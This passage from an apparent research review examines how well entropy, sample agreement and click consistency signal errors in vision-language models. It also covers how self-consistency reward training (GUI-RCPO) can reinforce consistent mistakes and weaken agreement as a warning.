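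Azad and colleagues also treat low token entropy as a sign of better uncertainty quantification, which confuses being certain with being right. On MathVision, a set of visual maths problems, Gemma 3 27B had an average entropy of 0.137, roughly that of giving one option 97% probability and another 3%, yet it answered only 33.3% of the problems correctly. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had an entropy of 1.154 and answered 37.9% correctly. Gemma does better by their measure, but Qwen's higher entropy was much more appropriate given how often both models were wrong.

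AUROC is a fairer test of whether model size helps. On the clinical benchmark, the best signal's AUROC rose from 0.657 for Qwen2-VL-7B to 0.720 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, but it was slightly lower for the larger MedGemma than for the smaller one.

Model size may also change which errors remain. Tan and colleagues counted errors in text models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If this holds for vision-language models, a larger model will be wrong less often, but sample agreement will miss a larger share of its errors.

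Mathematical questions were among the hardest for the models that Azad and colleagues tested. Accuracy on MathVision ranged from 16.5% to 37.9%, and the lists usually contained four or five options out of at most six. MMMU-Pro was similarly difficult, with lists of about eight options out of ten. But the prompts told models to reply with only the option's letter, so they couldn't work through a calculation first. When Welch and colleagues let Qwen3-VL-8B reason, sample agreement ranked its answers better on visual maths than on any of their other datasets. The poor results may therefore be due more to the lack of working than to the maths itself.

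### Training a model to agree with itself

Models can also be trained for consistency, which raises accuracy. GUI-RCPO, the reinforcement-learning version of GUI-RC's voting method, rewards a model for predictions that match its own consensus. Du and colleagues sampled 16 predictions per task and counted the votes as in GUI-RC. The reward for a predicted region is its average votes per pixel, divided by the highest vote count of any pixel on the screen. They trained on the 1,272 tasks of ScreenSpot-v2 without using the correct answers.

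Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy on those tasks rose from 80.1% to 85.1%. The training also helped on ScreenSpot-Pro, which wasn't part of the training, raising Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 19.8% to 25.9%. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, already trained for computer use, gained only 0.5 points there.

The same reward can strengthen a consistent error. Suppose 12 of the 16 samples draw the same box around the wrong icon and the other four draw the same box around the right one. The wrong box gets a reward of 12/12, or 1, and the right box gets 4/12, or 0.33. Training then pushes the model towards the wrong icon. Before training, an agreement of 0.75 would have given some warning of the error. If all 16 samples choose the wrong icon after training, agreement rises to 1 and the warning disappears, although the model's usual answer hasn't changed.

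Research on text models describes the same danger. *CoRE* (2026) explains that when errors are scattered over many answers, training still penalises most wrong samples, because they disagree even with a wrong majority. When errors coincide on the same answer, training rewards that answer, penalises the right one and can amplify the mistake with each update. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that majority-vote rewards can reinforce wrong behaviour. Errors coincide in this way when a model chooses between two similar icons.

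It seems likely that agreement says less about correctness after such training, but this is an inference. No published study seems to have measured the AUROC of agreement before and after. The closest evidence is how much voting still helps:

| Model and benchmark | Gain from voting before training | Gain after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, ScreenSpot-v2 | 2.52 points | 1.18 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, ScreenSpot-Pro | 3.41 points | 1.52 points |
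| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ScreenSpot-v2 | 2.04 points | 0.86 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ScreenSpot-Pro | 4.17 points | 0.76 points |

The gains from voting fell by more than half in every case, even though Du and colleagues raised the temperature after training to get more varied predictions. The samples seem to contain less useful disagreement than they did before training. But these gains measure how often the consensus corrects a click, not how well agreement separates right clicks from wrong ones.

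Training with the zoom consistency loss could also change how well the distance between a model's clicks in different views signals an error. *Spatially Stable GUI Grounding via Zoom Consistency Loss* attributes many errors to unstable focus on cluttered screens. If the training mainly removes that instability, correct clicks should move less between views, and a large distance might become a better warning than before. But if it also teaches the model to repeat its mistakes, a small distance becomes weaker evidence that a click is correct. Measuring the distance on the same tasks before and after training would show which effect is larger.
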